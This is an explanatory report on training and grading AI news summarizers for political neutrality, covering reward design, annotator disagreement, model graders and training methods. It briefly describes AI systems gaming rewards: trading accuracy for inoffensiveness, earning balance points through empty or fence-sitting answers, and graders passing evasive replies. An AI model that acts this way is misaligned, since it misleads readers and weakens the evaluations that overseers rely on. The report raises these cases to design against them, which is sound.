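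Training the summarizer to equalize these counts would make it less accurate. It could correct ten claims from each side and appear balanced while leaving 20 of the opponents' false claims uncorrected. It is fairer to compare the share of each side's false claims that the summarizer corrects. That share is 100 percent for both sides if it corrects everything, but if it corrects ten from each, the share is 33 percent for opponents and 100 percent for supporters.

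There is also evidence that training for truthfulness can produce a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which learn to score text from pairs of better and worse examples. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a small open model, on four sets of true and false statements. The sets covered science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that often attract false answers, and very simple facts written by language models. The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

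Left-leaning statements had a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left, so truthfulness data are not the only possible source of such a lean.

One explanation is that the training data contained political claims. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. Another is that false statements and right-leaning statements happened to share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the simple facts, so style may explain that result, but its results did not clearly match on the other three datasets.

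The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the truth-trained models lean left simply because the facts favor the left. If that were the reason, the lean should be especially large on climate change, where the scientific evidence supports a claim that many on the right reject. Yet the lean on climate change was not significantly different from that on the study's baseline topic. It was largest on labor unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty and taxes. Also, a science dataset could not show whether many political statements, such as "the death penalty is a just punishment", are true or false.

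The models may instead have drawn on associations from their earlier training, or the test statements may have differed in ways that word sequences don't capture. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote those statements, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated text can introduce its own bias. They don't identify the cause. Later tests of complete models suggest that a strong lean isn't inevitable. For example, the best models in Anthropic's paired-prompt test were highly even-handed, although that test doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness training.

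A developer should therefore measure slant before and after adding an accuracy reward. If slant changes, they should read the summaries that caused the change. A shift that comes from correcting false claims is no reason to weaken the accuracy reward, but they should fix any shift in how the model words disputes about values.

### Accuracy as a gate or as a weight

A reward can combine accuracy and neutrality in two ways. It can be a weighted average of an accuracy score and a neutrality score, or it can use accuracy as a gate, so that a summary that fails the accuracy check gets zero and only summaries that pass are scored on neutrality.

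Consider two summaries of the school-fees story. One reports the critics' claim of "millions" without a correction, and the other adds the correct figure. Suppose a grader gives them these scores:

| Summary | Accuracy | Neutrality | Reward with equal weights | Reward with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Claim and correction | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 |

With equal weights, training would favor the misleading summary. The corrected summary wins only if accuracy gets more than about 55 percent of the weight. Even at 70 percent, a slightly less accurate summary can still win. A summary that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 1.0 for neutrality would get 0.93 overall, while one that scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.7 for neutrality would get 0.91. A model could learn to give up a little accuracy whenever doing so made a summary less likely to offend.

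The gate prevents this trade, but it also gives zero reward to any summary that the accuracy checker wrongly marks as inaccurate. In the spring of 2020, a checker that relied on published expert statements might have given zero to any summary that left the origin of COVID-19 open. A gate also provides no guidance if every summary the model tries fails, because they all get the same reward. The gate should therefore cover only claims that the developer can check against settled evidence.

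Claude's constitution uses both weighing and filtering. Askell and colleagues describe Claude's general priorities as "holistic rather than strict", so more important values usually dominate but don't automatically cancel the rest. A short list of absolute prohibitions works as a filter. They want honesty, which isn't on that list, to function as "something quite similar". They ask for neutral terminology only "where possible", alongside factual accuracy. The closest equivalent for a summarizer is to reject falsehoods outright and weigh considerations such as neutrality when choosing among accurate wordings.

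Their idea of honesty also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, so checking each sentence isn't enough. A grader can't tell whether a model meant to mislead, but it can test the impression a summary leaves. A second model could read only the summary and answer factual questions such as "Roughly how many families would the school-fees change affect?" An answer of "I don't know" may just mean the summary was short, whereas "millions" means the summary misled the reader and should fail the gate.

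A vague summary such as "Politicians disagree about taxing school fees" would pass this test and probably score well on neutrality, so the gate must also require the summary to state the article's main claim. Before a grader can enforce the use of a disputed word such as "torture", it needs a written definition of the word and a record of the facts that meet it. Otherwise, the grader would be enforcing its own opinion of the word, and the gate could reject a whole summary because of that opinion.

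## Handling disagreement among annotators

Developers usually check a grader's scores against labels from human annotators, who often disagree about whether a text is neutral. Suppose ten annotators read "A man who police say was armed died in an officer-involved shooting" and six call it biased. The other four may have been careless, misunderstood the instructions, or had a good reason to read the sentence differently. The developer has to find out which, then decide how to label the sentence.

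### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of items to which two people give the same label, looks too high when one label is much more common than the other, as it did for the mpox coders. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement you would expect if both annotators assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now.

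The correction can make a large difference in Anthropic's paired-prompt test, where a grader decides whether a model treated two opposed political requests even-handedly. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92 percent of pairs, while human raters in a similar evaluation agreed 85 percent of the time. Those figures look close. But suppose every rater, human or model, judges 90 percent of pairs to be even-handed. Two raters choosing at random would then both pass a pair 81 percent of the time and both fail it 1 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 82 percent. Kappa is

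- (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17 for the people
- (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56 for the graders.

For example, if each rater failed 20 of 200 pairs, the two people would agree on only five failures and the two graders on 12, compared with two expected by chance.

The 90 percent is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If the people had passed only 80 percent of their pairs, chance agreement would be 68 percent and their kappa would be 0.53, almost as high as the graders'. Anyone who publishes raw agreement should therefore also publish how often each label occurred.

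Many studies of framing instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Media Frames Corpus* that alpha estimates chance from all annotators' labels pooled together, whereas kappa uses how often each annotator chooses each label. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels, which is useful because annotators rarely all label every item.

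Alpha can also give small differences between ratings less weight than large ones. One common version squares the difference, so on a six-point scale of bias, a 3 against a 4 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 6 counts as 25. A measure of exact agreement would count both pairs equally as disagreements. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, the language models that rated encyclopedia articles gave exactly the same rating only 24 percent of the time, but their ratings were within one point 88 percent of the time, and alpha was 0.40. They mostly agreed on which way an article leaned but differed in how strict they were. A constant difference in strictness doesn't matter if a developer only needs to rank summaries, but it changes which summaries pass if they have to reach a fixed score.

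### How well people agree about frames and bias

Several datasets show how much agreement to expect among annotators. Undergraduates labeled the frames in news articles for the Media Frames Corpus. In *MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021), ten crowd workers judged whether each of 1,700 news sentences was biased. Eight trained annotators later relabeled the same sentences for BABE, the dataset described in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022). In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans rated whole articles for four kinds of bias.

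| What they labeled | Whose labels the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main frame of an article (Media Frames Corpus) | Pairs of students, after a second look at disputed cases | α = 0.78 |
| Exact passages that express a frame (Media Frames Corpus) | Individual students | α = 0.08 to 0.23 |
| Whether a sentence is biased (MBIC) | Crowd workers | κ = 0.21 |
| Whether a sentence is biased (BABE) | Trained annotators | α = 0.39 |
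| Political bias in an article (Wessel and colleagues) | Crowd workers with the same definition | α = 0.56 |
| Linguistic bias in an article (Wessel and colleagues) | Crowd workers with the same definition | α = 0.17 |
| Whether a summary is framed (Pastorino and Moosavi) | A jury of language models and an expert | κ = 0.616 |

The two highest figures are easy to misread. To get 0.78, Card and colleagues had pairs of students label three batches of 100 articles. Each pair then got back the articles they disagreed on, which also went to a new pair who could see the original choices. If the original pair had agreed on an article, their label counted for both pairs, so only the disputed articles could lower the score. This is a fair test of whether the second look gives stable results, but it doesn't show how often two people agree when they first read an article.

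Pastorino and Moosavi's figure of 0.616 measures agreement between their jury and what were mostly one expert's labels, not agreement between people. It doesn't show how often two experts would agree independently, so we can't tell whether 0.616 is close to the best a jury could do.

The comparison between MBIC and BABE is more direct because the sentences are the same. Agreement was nearly twice as high among the trained annotators, who called 44 percent of the sentences biased, compared with 60 percent for the crowd. The trained annotators were master's students with at least six months of experience in the field. They met weekly for three weeks to discuss their labels, and Spinde and colleagues kept a label only if the annotator could explain it, which led them to discard one annotator's labels. Some of the higher agreement therefore comes from filtering, and some may come from students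 learning what the researchers counted as bias. Labeling BABE's 3,700 sentences this way cost about €10,000.

Even so, 0.39 is low. A developer who scored a grader against a single trained annotator would mark it wrong in many cases where a second trained annotator would have agreed with it.

### Why annotators disagree

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Unclear guidelines are the easiest cause to fix. Wessel and colleagues gave different raters different definitions of "linguistic bias" from the research literature and had them rate the same 300 articles from 1 to 6. The average rating was 3.77 for a definition about biased word choice, 3.40 for one about grammar that obscures who acted, and 2.97 for one about demeaning labels. Adding explanation and examples to a definition made much less difference than changing its subject.

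Annotators could easily disagree in this way about the police summary. One looking for insulting words would find none, while one checking whether the summary says who fired would object to "officer-involved shooting". Both would be following guidelines that only say "mark biased language". The remedy is to ask about insulting words and missing actors separately, since a longer explanation of "biased" would probably leave the annotators disagreeing.

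Carelessness adds random errors. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, people spent 41 percent less time on the sixth article than on the first, although their ratings didn't drift up or down. Spinde and colleagues tried to keep MBIC's crowd workers attentive by paying a small bonus for each biased word that somebody else also marked, and deducting a little for each word that nobody else marked. That discourages random clicking, but it also penalizes the only person to notice a real problem. Showing annotators a few items twice without telling them, as Wessel and colleagues suggest for future work, is better. If people often contradict their own earlier labels, much of the disagreement between them is probably noise, and more labels per item will help.

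Some texts support two readings. Card and colleagues give the example of a newspaper editorial which said that critics of illegal immigration had cogent arguments for stricter policies. One student labeled the passage as policy and the other as public opinion, and neither was wrong. Card and colleagues try to reduce mistakes but deliberately keep disagreements like this one, because readers will also understand the passage differently. Training the annotators until they agreed would only hide this difference.

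The last cause, the annotators' own politics, is the hardest to handle because people can apply clear guidelines carefully and still differ.

### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and American news programs discussed how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of this coverage and rated it from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students thought the programs were biased against Israel, rating them 2.9 on average, while pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favor, rating them 6.7.

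Vallone and colleagues found two reasons. First, the groups remembered the coverage differently. Pro-Israeli students thought 16 percent of the references to Israel were favorable and 57 percent unfavorable, while pro-Arab students put the figures at 42 and 26 percent. Second, the groups had different standards for fairness. They still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair after the researchers adjusted for what each student had perceived. A person who is sure that one side is mostly to blame will see an account that divides the blame equally as distorted.

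Annotators are unlikely to misremember much of a two-sentence summary, especially if they can look at it while answering, but they would still judge it by different standards. Asking "Does the summary include the family's reply?" instead of "Is it fair?" should help, because the answer to the first question doesn't depend on who the annotator thinks was in the right.

Finding better-informed annotators may not help. In both partisan groups, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side. A developer also can't simply treat uncommitted people's ratings as correct. The neutral students' average was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli group's, but those who knew more about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two partisan groups'.

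The effect also doesn't appear on every topic. Before the Beirut study, the same researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate articles about the 1980 election after it was over. The supporters showed no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few still felt strongly about either candidate. Annotators' politics should therefore matter most for the disputes people care about most, which are also the hardest to summarize neutrally.

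Newer studies also find that people's politics affect how they label text. Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, had 214 people mark biased words in short statements. The strongest predictor of missing them was a match between the statement's politics and the reader's own. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), annotators judged whether comments on LGBTQ+ news were supportive, and Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either did with Republicans. *In Plain Sight* (2019), which introduced the BASIL dataset, reports that annotators sometimes marked a policy they disliked as bias. For example, a liberal might label a factual statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as negative toward that politician.

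The small effect that Wessel and colleagues found doesn't necessarily contradict this. Raters' political orientation changed ratings by less than a tenth of a point, but that is an average over articles from left, center and right outlets. If conservatives see more bias in left-leaning articles and liberals see more in right-leaning ones, the two groups' overall averages can be identical. To find the effect, a developer has to compare each annotator's politics with the slant of each text, as Hinterreiter did.

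Hiding political cues can reduce disagreement among annotators. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites an experiment in which people coding political statements relied partly on the name of the party that made them. Researchers can remove outlet names before annotators see a summary, but they often can't remove party names, because the parties are part of the story.

### Turning disagreement into a label

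Most datasets settle disagreement by majority vote. This is simple, but it fails when opinion splits evenly, which left 149 sentences in MBIC without a label. The result also depends on who the annotators are. According to *Voices in a Crowd* (2024), 44.3 percent of MBIC's annotators leaned left, 26.7 percent leaned right and 29.1 percent were in the center. If everyone on the left and nobody on the right calls a sentence biased, a fifth of the centrists must agree to make a majority, whereas four fifths must agree if the sides are reversed.

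In an invented example, the developer asks 60 supporters and 40 opponents of the congestion charge whether each of two summaries of the dispute is fair.

| Summary | Supporters who say it's fair | Opponents who say it's fair | All 100 people | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted toward the charge | 90% | 30% | 66% | 30% |
| Even-handed | 65% | 60% | 63% | 60% |

A majority vote labels both summaries fair, so training on it would not favor the second. Using the overall percentage as the score is worse, because the slanted summary scores higher. Both rules reward pleasing whichever side has more annotators. Recruiting equal numbers from each side would fix this example, since the averages would become 60 and 62.5 percent, but a summary that one side liked enough could still win.

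Using expert annotators rewards the model for whatever those experts have learned to look for. This works well for questions with a technical answer, such as whether a sentence says who fired. It works less well for judging whether a summary is fair to opponents of the charge, because a team trained together may share a blind spot that high agreement within the team wouldn't reveal.

Another option is to keep the whole distribution of labels and train the grader to predict it. A prediction that 66 percent of people would call a summary fair is more informative than the label "fair", and the grader isn't penalized for being unsure about an ambiguous text. But the distribution alone doesn't show whether a summary puzzled everyone a little or infuriated one side, which is why 66 and 63 percent in the table look like nearly the same result.

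Separate scores for each political group show where the groups disagree. *Hope vs. Hate* trained one model on Democrats' labels, one on Republicans' and one on Independents', and found that performance was worse on the Republican labels than on the other two. A developer who scores the groups separately should therefore check that the grader predicts each group about equally well. The developer must also turn the scores into a single reward, and could do so by taking the lowest.

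The minimum across groups gives the slanted summary 30 percent and the even-handed one 60. A model can raise this score only by improving the summary for whichever side likes it least. Bridging systems, which promote content that people with opposed views both approve of, use the same idea. Community Notes on the social network X, for example, shows a note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings find it helpful. The minimum differs slightly from the equal-approval rule of Stray and colleagues, which favors the smallest gap between groups. The minimum ranks a summary that scores 90 and 60 percent above one that scores 58 and 62, while their rule ranks it below.

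This rule also has drawbacks. A single group can hold down a summary's score by objecting to any mention of the other side or to an accurate correction. Sampling error also lowers the minimum, especially when panels are small. Suppose 60 percent of each of two groups would call a summary fair. If the developer asks ten people from each group, the lower of the two results will average about 51 percent. With 100 from each, it will average about 57 percent. Scores are therefore comparable only if the panels are the same size.

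### Slant as users perceive it

Annotators' judgments can still be useful when groups disagree. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant and found it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats found it in those of seven.

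In the Beirut study the two sides disagreed about the direction of the slant, but here both saw the answers as leaning left. If Democrats had only been reacting to criticism of their own views, they should have seen the answers as leaning right. Their agreement makes it more likely that the answers did lean left, at least by the standards of American readers. For instance, one Alibaba model said the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

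Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, and people trusted them more. Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a later round of the study, on models available by late summer 2025. In that round, Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that raters considered unslanted. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on ratings from both sides, but it may be partly circular, because a person who likes an answer may be more inclined to call it unslanted.

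The study covers answers to policy questions, many of which depend on values, and its models are now old. Hall acknowledges that perceived neutrality, like approval, doesn't show that an answer is correct. Perceived slant is therefore a good measure of how neutrally a summary words a disagreement about values, but a poor measure of whether the summary should have included a fact.

### Whether graders solve the problem

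Model graders are cheaper than human annotators and agree with each other more, which makes them an appealing substitute. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of pairs, more than it did with GPT-5. The overall even-handedness scores that Sonnet and GPT-5 gave the tested models had a correlation of 0.86, though this is based on only six models.

Graders can be consistent and still be wrong. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded, and looked into why the two disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 had passed some pairs of responses that Claude had failed. In some of these, one response sounded helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request, for instance by saying only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. In others, both sides got a helpful answer but one was clearly more persuasive.

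An even-handedness test is meant to catch this kind of failure. A summarizer might give a full account of the column in favor of the congestion charge but describe the column against it only as "a contribution to a complex debate". A grader with GPT-5's habit could pass the pair. An overall agreement rate of 92 percent doesn't rule this out, because the other 8 percent may be mostly one kind of mistake.

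Wessel and colleagues gave language models the same articles and definitions as human annotators. Ratings from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the type of bias, but correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Wessel and colleagues warn that agreement between models can therefore look reassuring while hiding an error the models share.

Part of that gap may be noise in the human ratings. Overall alpha in the study was 0.39, so even a grader that perfectly predicted the average person's rating would correlate with one individual's rating at only about 0.62 (the square root of 0.39). But the models also rated bias lower than people did, averaging 2.1 to 2.5 compared with 3.1, and random noise wouldn't cause that.

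Changing a definition also affected models' ratings more than people's. For linguistic bias, it moved people's average rating by up to 0.84 points and the models' by 1.08 to 1.47. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, however, deleting a general definition of neutrality left most ratings unchanged. The two results are compatible if model graders apply a default notion of neutrality when the prompt doesn't define it, and follow a specific definition quite literally when it does. Following definitions literally is useful to a developer with a precise rubric, but it also means that any mistake in the rubric will affect every score.

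Models can also share a political bias. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognized 19.2 percent of "far left" content but only 2.0 percent of "far right" content. Several models with this bias could agree almost perfectly when grading summaries, and rewarding the summaries they rate as neutral would push the summarizer to the right.

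Model judges need checking against people, preferably from more than one political side. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score from three model judges with the average from three people on 100 responses, and found a correlation of 0.626. The researchers deliberately chose responses from the test condition where the judges agreed least, so the correlation may be lower than in the other conditions. But the three people were volunteers from the researchers' own lab, and their average can't show whether conservatives and liberals would both accept the judges' scores.

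*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat different countries in international conflicts, has a more thorough design. Its main judge came from a different developer than any of the tested models. The researchers also rescored every pair of responses with a second judge, hid the countries' names to test whether the judge favored any country, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference.

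A developer of news summaries could do the same with party and outlet names, and report the grader's agreement with left-leaning and right-leaning annotators separately. They should also add some pairs with a known fault, such as a full summary of one column next to a vague summary of the opposing one. The correct verdict on those pairs is known in advance, so a grader that passes them has a problem even if it agrees closely with other graders.

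## Training a model towards the target

A developer with a neutrality target, a rubric and a grader can train the model by having it imitate reference summaries or by using reinforcement learning. The evidence for the two approaches is hard to compare because researchers tested the imitation methods below on news summaries, but tested the reward methods only on answers to political questions and requests.

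### Learning from reference summaries

The website AllSides shows how left-leaning, center and right-leaning American outlets reported the same event, and its experts write a neutral roundup of each set of articles. For NeuS, Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 of these sets in 2022 and trained BART, a tiny language model by today's standards, to write the roundup from the three articles. They shuffled the articles so the model couldn't use their political order as a shortcut.

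Lee and colleagues' model writes the headline before the body. Each word it writes depends on the words before it, so a neutral headline makes a neutral body more likely. They chose this order after noticing that headlines usually reveal an article's frame. In a set of articles about an investigation of President Trump's associates, the center outlet reported in its headline that a House panel had requested documents, while the right-leaning outlet's headline began "Dems Continue Their Assault on The Trump Administration".

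A version trained without headlines summarized this set by copying a sentence from the right-leaning article that called an earlier investigation "a waste of time and taxpayer money". The headline-first version reported the request for documents instead, but it named the wrong committee. Although it was more neutral, the headline-first version seems to have been less accurate overall. It scored 46 percent on an automatic test of whether summaries agree with their sources, while the version trained without headlines scored 58.5 percent.

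Lee and colleagues also devised a score for biased wording. A program deletes every word of the summary that also appears in the expert's reference, so a summary can use "riot" without penalty if the expert did. It then uses a published word list to find the clearly positive and clearly negative words that remain, and adds up their arousal, a rating of emotional intensity. The source articles scored 10.40 on average, the version trained without headlines 2.85 and the headline-first version 2.53. To test the score, annotators from outside the United States, who said they favored neither American party, picked the more biased summary in each of 50 pairs. The score matched the majority's choice 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

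The score is good enough for comparing systems but would make a poor reward. It sums over words instead of averaging, so shorter summaries tend to score better and an empty one gets a perfect zero. "Died in an officer-involved shooting" would also probably score better than "shot and killed", unless the reference used the second phrase.

Later researchers kept the AllSides data but changed what the model learns from it. Training by imitation adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which is normally higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the reference. *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss* (Bang, Lee and Fung, 2023) added a term that penalizes differences in polarity between the opposed articles, and trained the model to turn articles from either end of the political spectrum into articles from the other. A model that can do this has presumably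 learned which features of a story vary with the outlet's politics. Bang and colleagues found that the extra term helped most when it targeted the skewed selection of facts.

Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, instead give the model a graph of the events each outlet reported. Their software finds the events in the three articles and records how each article connects them, such as which event came first or caused another. It also marks events that an article describes in moral terms and links mentions of the same event across articles. An event that all three outlets report is probably central, while one that only the right-leaning outlet reports may be there to support that outlet's frame. The model receives the graph along with the articles, partly as text and partly as numbers that training adjusts.

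The table shows results on the AllSides data. Arousal is the wording score described above, and polarization is an automatic score for one-sided content. Lower is better for both.

| System | Arousal | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| NeuS, headline first | 2.53 | 38.5 |
| Polarity loss | 2.48 | Not reported |
| LED, a model for long texts, trained on the roundups | 2.45 | 32.0 |
| LED with the event graph | 1.97 | 28.1 |
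| Llama 2, trained on the roundups | 2.81 | 30.3 |
| Llama 2 with the event graph | 2.46 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4, with instructions only | 5.34 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 with the event graph | 3.60 | 31.8 |

The polarity loss improved on NeuS by only 0.05, and LED trained by ordinary imitation did about as well. The graph made more difference. In tests on Llama 2, labeling moral judgments was enough to produce most of the fall in arousal (calmer wording), and linking what the outlets' articles had in common was enough to produce most of the fall in polarization (a less one-sided choice of facts).

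Human raters found differences in the same direction, but smaller ones. Adding the graph raised Llama 2's rating for unbiased wording from 83 to 91 percent and its rating for unbiased content from 85 to 90 percent. The percentages seem to be based on about 40 summaries, so the second gain may be a difference of two summaries. GPT-4's polarization score was more than twice that of plain Llama 2, but its rating for unbiased content was only about five points lower, and raters found that it covered the sources best and invented the least.

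GPT-4's poor automatic scores may partly reflect how little information it was given about the kind of text Lei and Huang wanted. When they gave GPT-3.5, a similar model, a single example of a set of articles with its roundup, polarization fell from 77 to 44 without any training. Adding the graph lowered it to 32. A developer should try a few good examples in the prompt before paying for training.

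If training favors events that every outlet reports, the model might also learn to leave out information that only one outlet gathered, because it looks like that outlet's framing. For example, only one outlet might have interviewed the family of a man the police shot and reported their statement that he was holding a phone.

### What the model inherits

If the phrase "officer-involved shooting" appeared routinely in the AllSides roundups, a model trained on them would use it too. The arousal score couldn't detect this, because it ignores words in the reference, and the roundups are also the reference.

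Some methods copy the writers' style even more directly. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) uses a loss that pulls the model's internal representation of a summary toward those of expert-written summaries and away from those of polarized articles. The justification is that people generally regard expert summaries as less biased than press coverage. That may well be true, but the loss can't separate the experts' fairness from their other habits, such as how long their summaries are or which topics they find important.

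The references also determine what counts as a side. AllSides sorts outlets by their place in American politics, and its most common topics are elections, the White House and politics in general. This data gives a model few examples of local disputes such as the congestion charge, where the opposed groups may be drivers and bus passengers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that even the center articles contain framing. They warn that automatic neutralizing can replace a known outlet's bias with that of the annotators or the model, and recommend showing readers the original articles next to the summary.

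The easiest safeguard is to check the references before training on them. People from each side of a dispute can rate a sample, and the developer can discard or rewrite references that one side finds unfair.

### Rewarding a political manner

Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to shape how its Claude models discuss politics. In what it calls character training, the company writes traits in the first person and rewards responses that fit them more closely. One published trait begins "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". Two others are to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

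Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits. Claude's high scores for even-handedness don't show how much the training contributed, because the tested models were also instructed to be even-handed in their system prompt. Anthropic published no scores for a version without the training.

These traits describe a speaker, so they need adapting for a summarizer. An accurate summary of the column against the congestion charge will express the columnist's politics wherever it reports her argument. If a grader scored summaries only on whether readers could guess their political leaning, it would reward a model for weakening that argument. The trait should apply only to what the summarizer writes in its own voice.

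### Political Consistency Training

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, published their complete method, including the judges' instructions and every reward value. They wanted to remove bias that is hard to notice in a single answer. For example, a model might criticize Christianity at length but refuse to make a general case against Islam.

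The prompts came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which has about a thousand entries. A language model selected the roughly 500 that divide left from right in Western politics, and two sets of 500 prompts were written from these.

Each prompt in the first set asks for one side of an argument, in the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, position, movement or person associated with the left or the right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores how helpful each answer is from 0 to 5, and the corresponding rewards are −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2. A refusal scores 1, which gives a reward of −2. An answer that makes the case only in generalities gets a reward of −0.5. An answer gets the top reward if it commits to the case, supports it with specific evidence and deals with strong objections in a measured tone.

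The prompts in the second set take the form "Tell me about X". To show the judge what slanted answers on each topic look like, Gemini writes two anchor responses per topic before training begins. For the left anchor, its instructions are to act as a secret left-wing activist who seems neutral and makes no false claims but still tries to win the user over. The right anchor uses the same instructions, but with a right-wing activist.

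During training, Gemini compares each new answer with both anchors and places it on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right anchor), with 3 as balanced. It also has a list of 38 techniques to look for, such as burying a fact in the middle of a paragraph, using "claimed" for one side and "stated" for the other, and obscuring who did something. Finally, it gives the answer a separate score for substance. The reward is

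reward = balance points × substance points

A balanced answer gets 4 balance points, a somewhat slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1, whichever way it leans. For substance, an empty or broken answer gets 0 points, one that sits on the fence gets 1, and one that reaches a real conclusion gets 3. These are all the possible rewards:

| | Empty (0) | Fence-sitting (1) | Substantive (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
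| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the two scores prevents the model from earning points for balance by saying nothing. If Phan and colleagues had added them, a balanced but empty answer would get 4 + 0 = 4 out of a possible 7, the same as a substantive but strongly slanted answer (1 + 3). With multiplication, the empty answer gets 0 and the slanted one gets 3. Multiplying also makes balance worth more in more substantive answers. Removing a strong slant raises the reward by 9 for a substantive answer but by only 3 for a noncommittal one.

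A substantive answer with some slant gets 6 points and a balanced but evasive one gets 4, so training rewards a mild slant more than evasion. A developer who disagrees with that preference could reverse the ranking by reducing the points for substance from 3 to 1.5.

Phan and colleagues mix the two sets of prompts in one training run because each set alone encourages a different shortcut. A model trained only on "Tell me about X" could become uniformly cautious, and one trained only on requests for one side could adopt whatever slant the user asks for. The training reinforces answers that score above the average reward for their prompt.

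### What consistency training achieved

The test used 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, Phan and colleagues asked for praise and criticism of both subjects, using five wordings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the answers, so the trained model couldn't score well just by producing what Gemini rates highly. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric, and helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of the answers. All the commercial models in the table now have successors.

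| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The trained model, a small open model from Alibaba, beat every commercial model on both measures. Judge models from three other companies also gave it the highest average, though DeepSeek's judge scored its sentiment consistency at only 45.2 percent. One of the test's five wordings also appears in the training prompts, which makes the test easier. But the model improved about as much on requests such as "Argue that X is good", and its score on Anthropic's paired prompts rose from 82 to 98 percent.

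None of these tests involves summarizing an article, and the method would need changes before it could train a summarizer. The judge gives full substance points only to an answer that reaches its own verdict, and none to one that lists facts and both sides' views without evaluating them. A summary that said "Police say he had a gun, and his family say he was holding a phone" would therefore score close to zero on substance. For news summaries, substance should mean stating what happened and what the sides disagree about.

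The midpoint between two anchors can also be a bad target. For a story about whether vaccines cause autism, an answer halfway between opposed activists could be falsely balanced. The judge's list of techniques includes false balance, but the reward includes no fact check, so a developer would have to add an accuracy gate.

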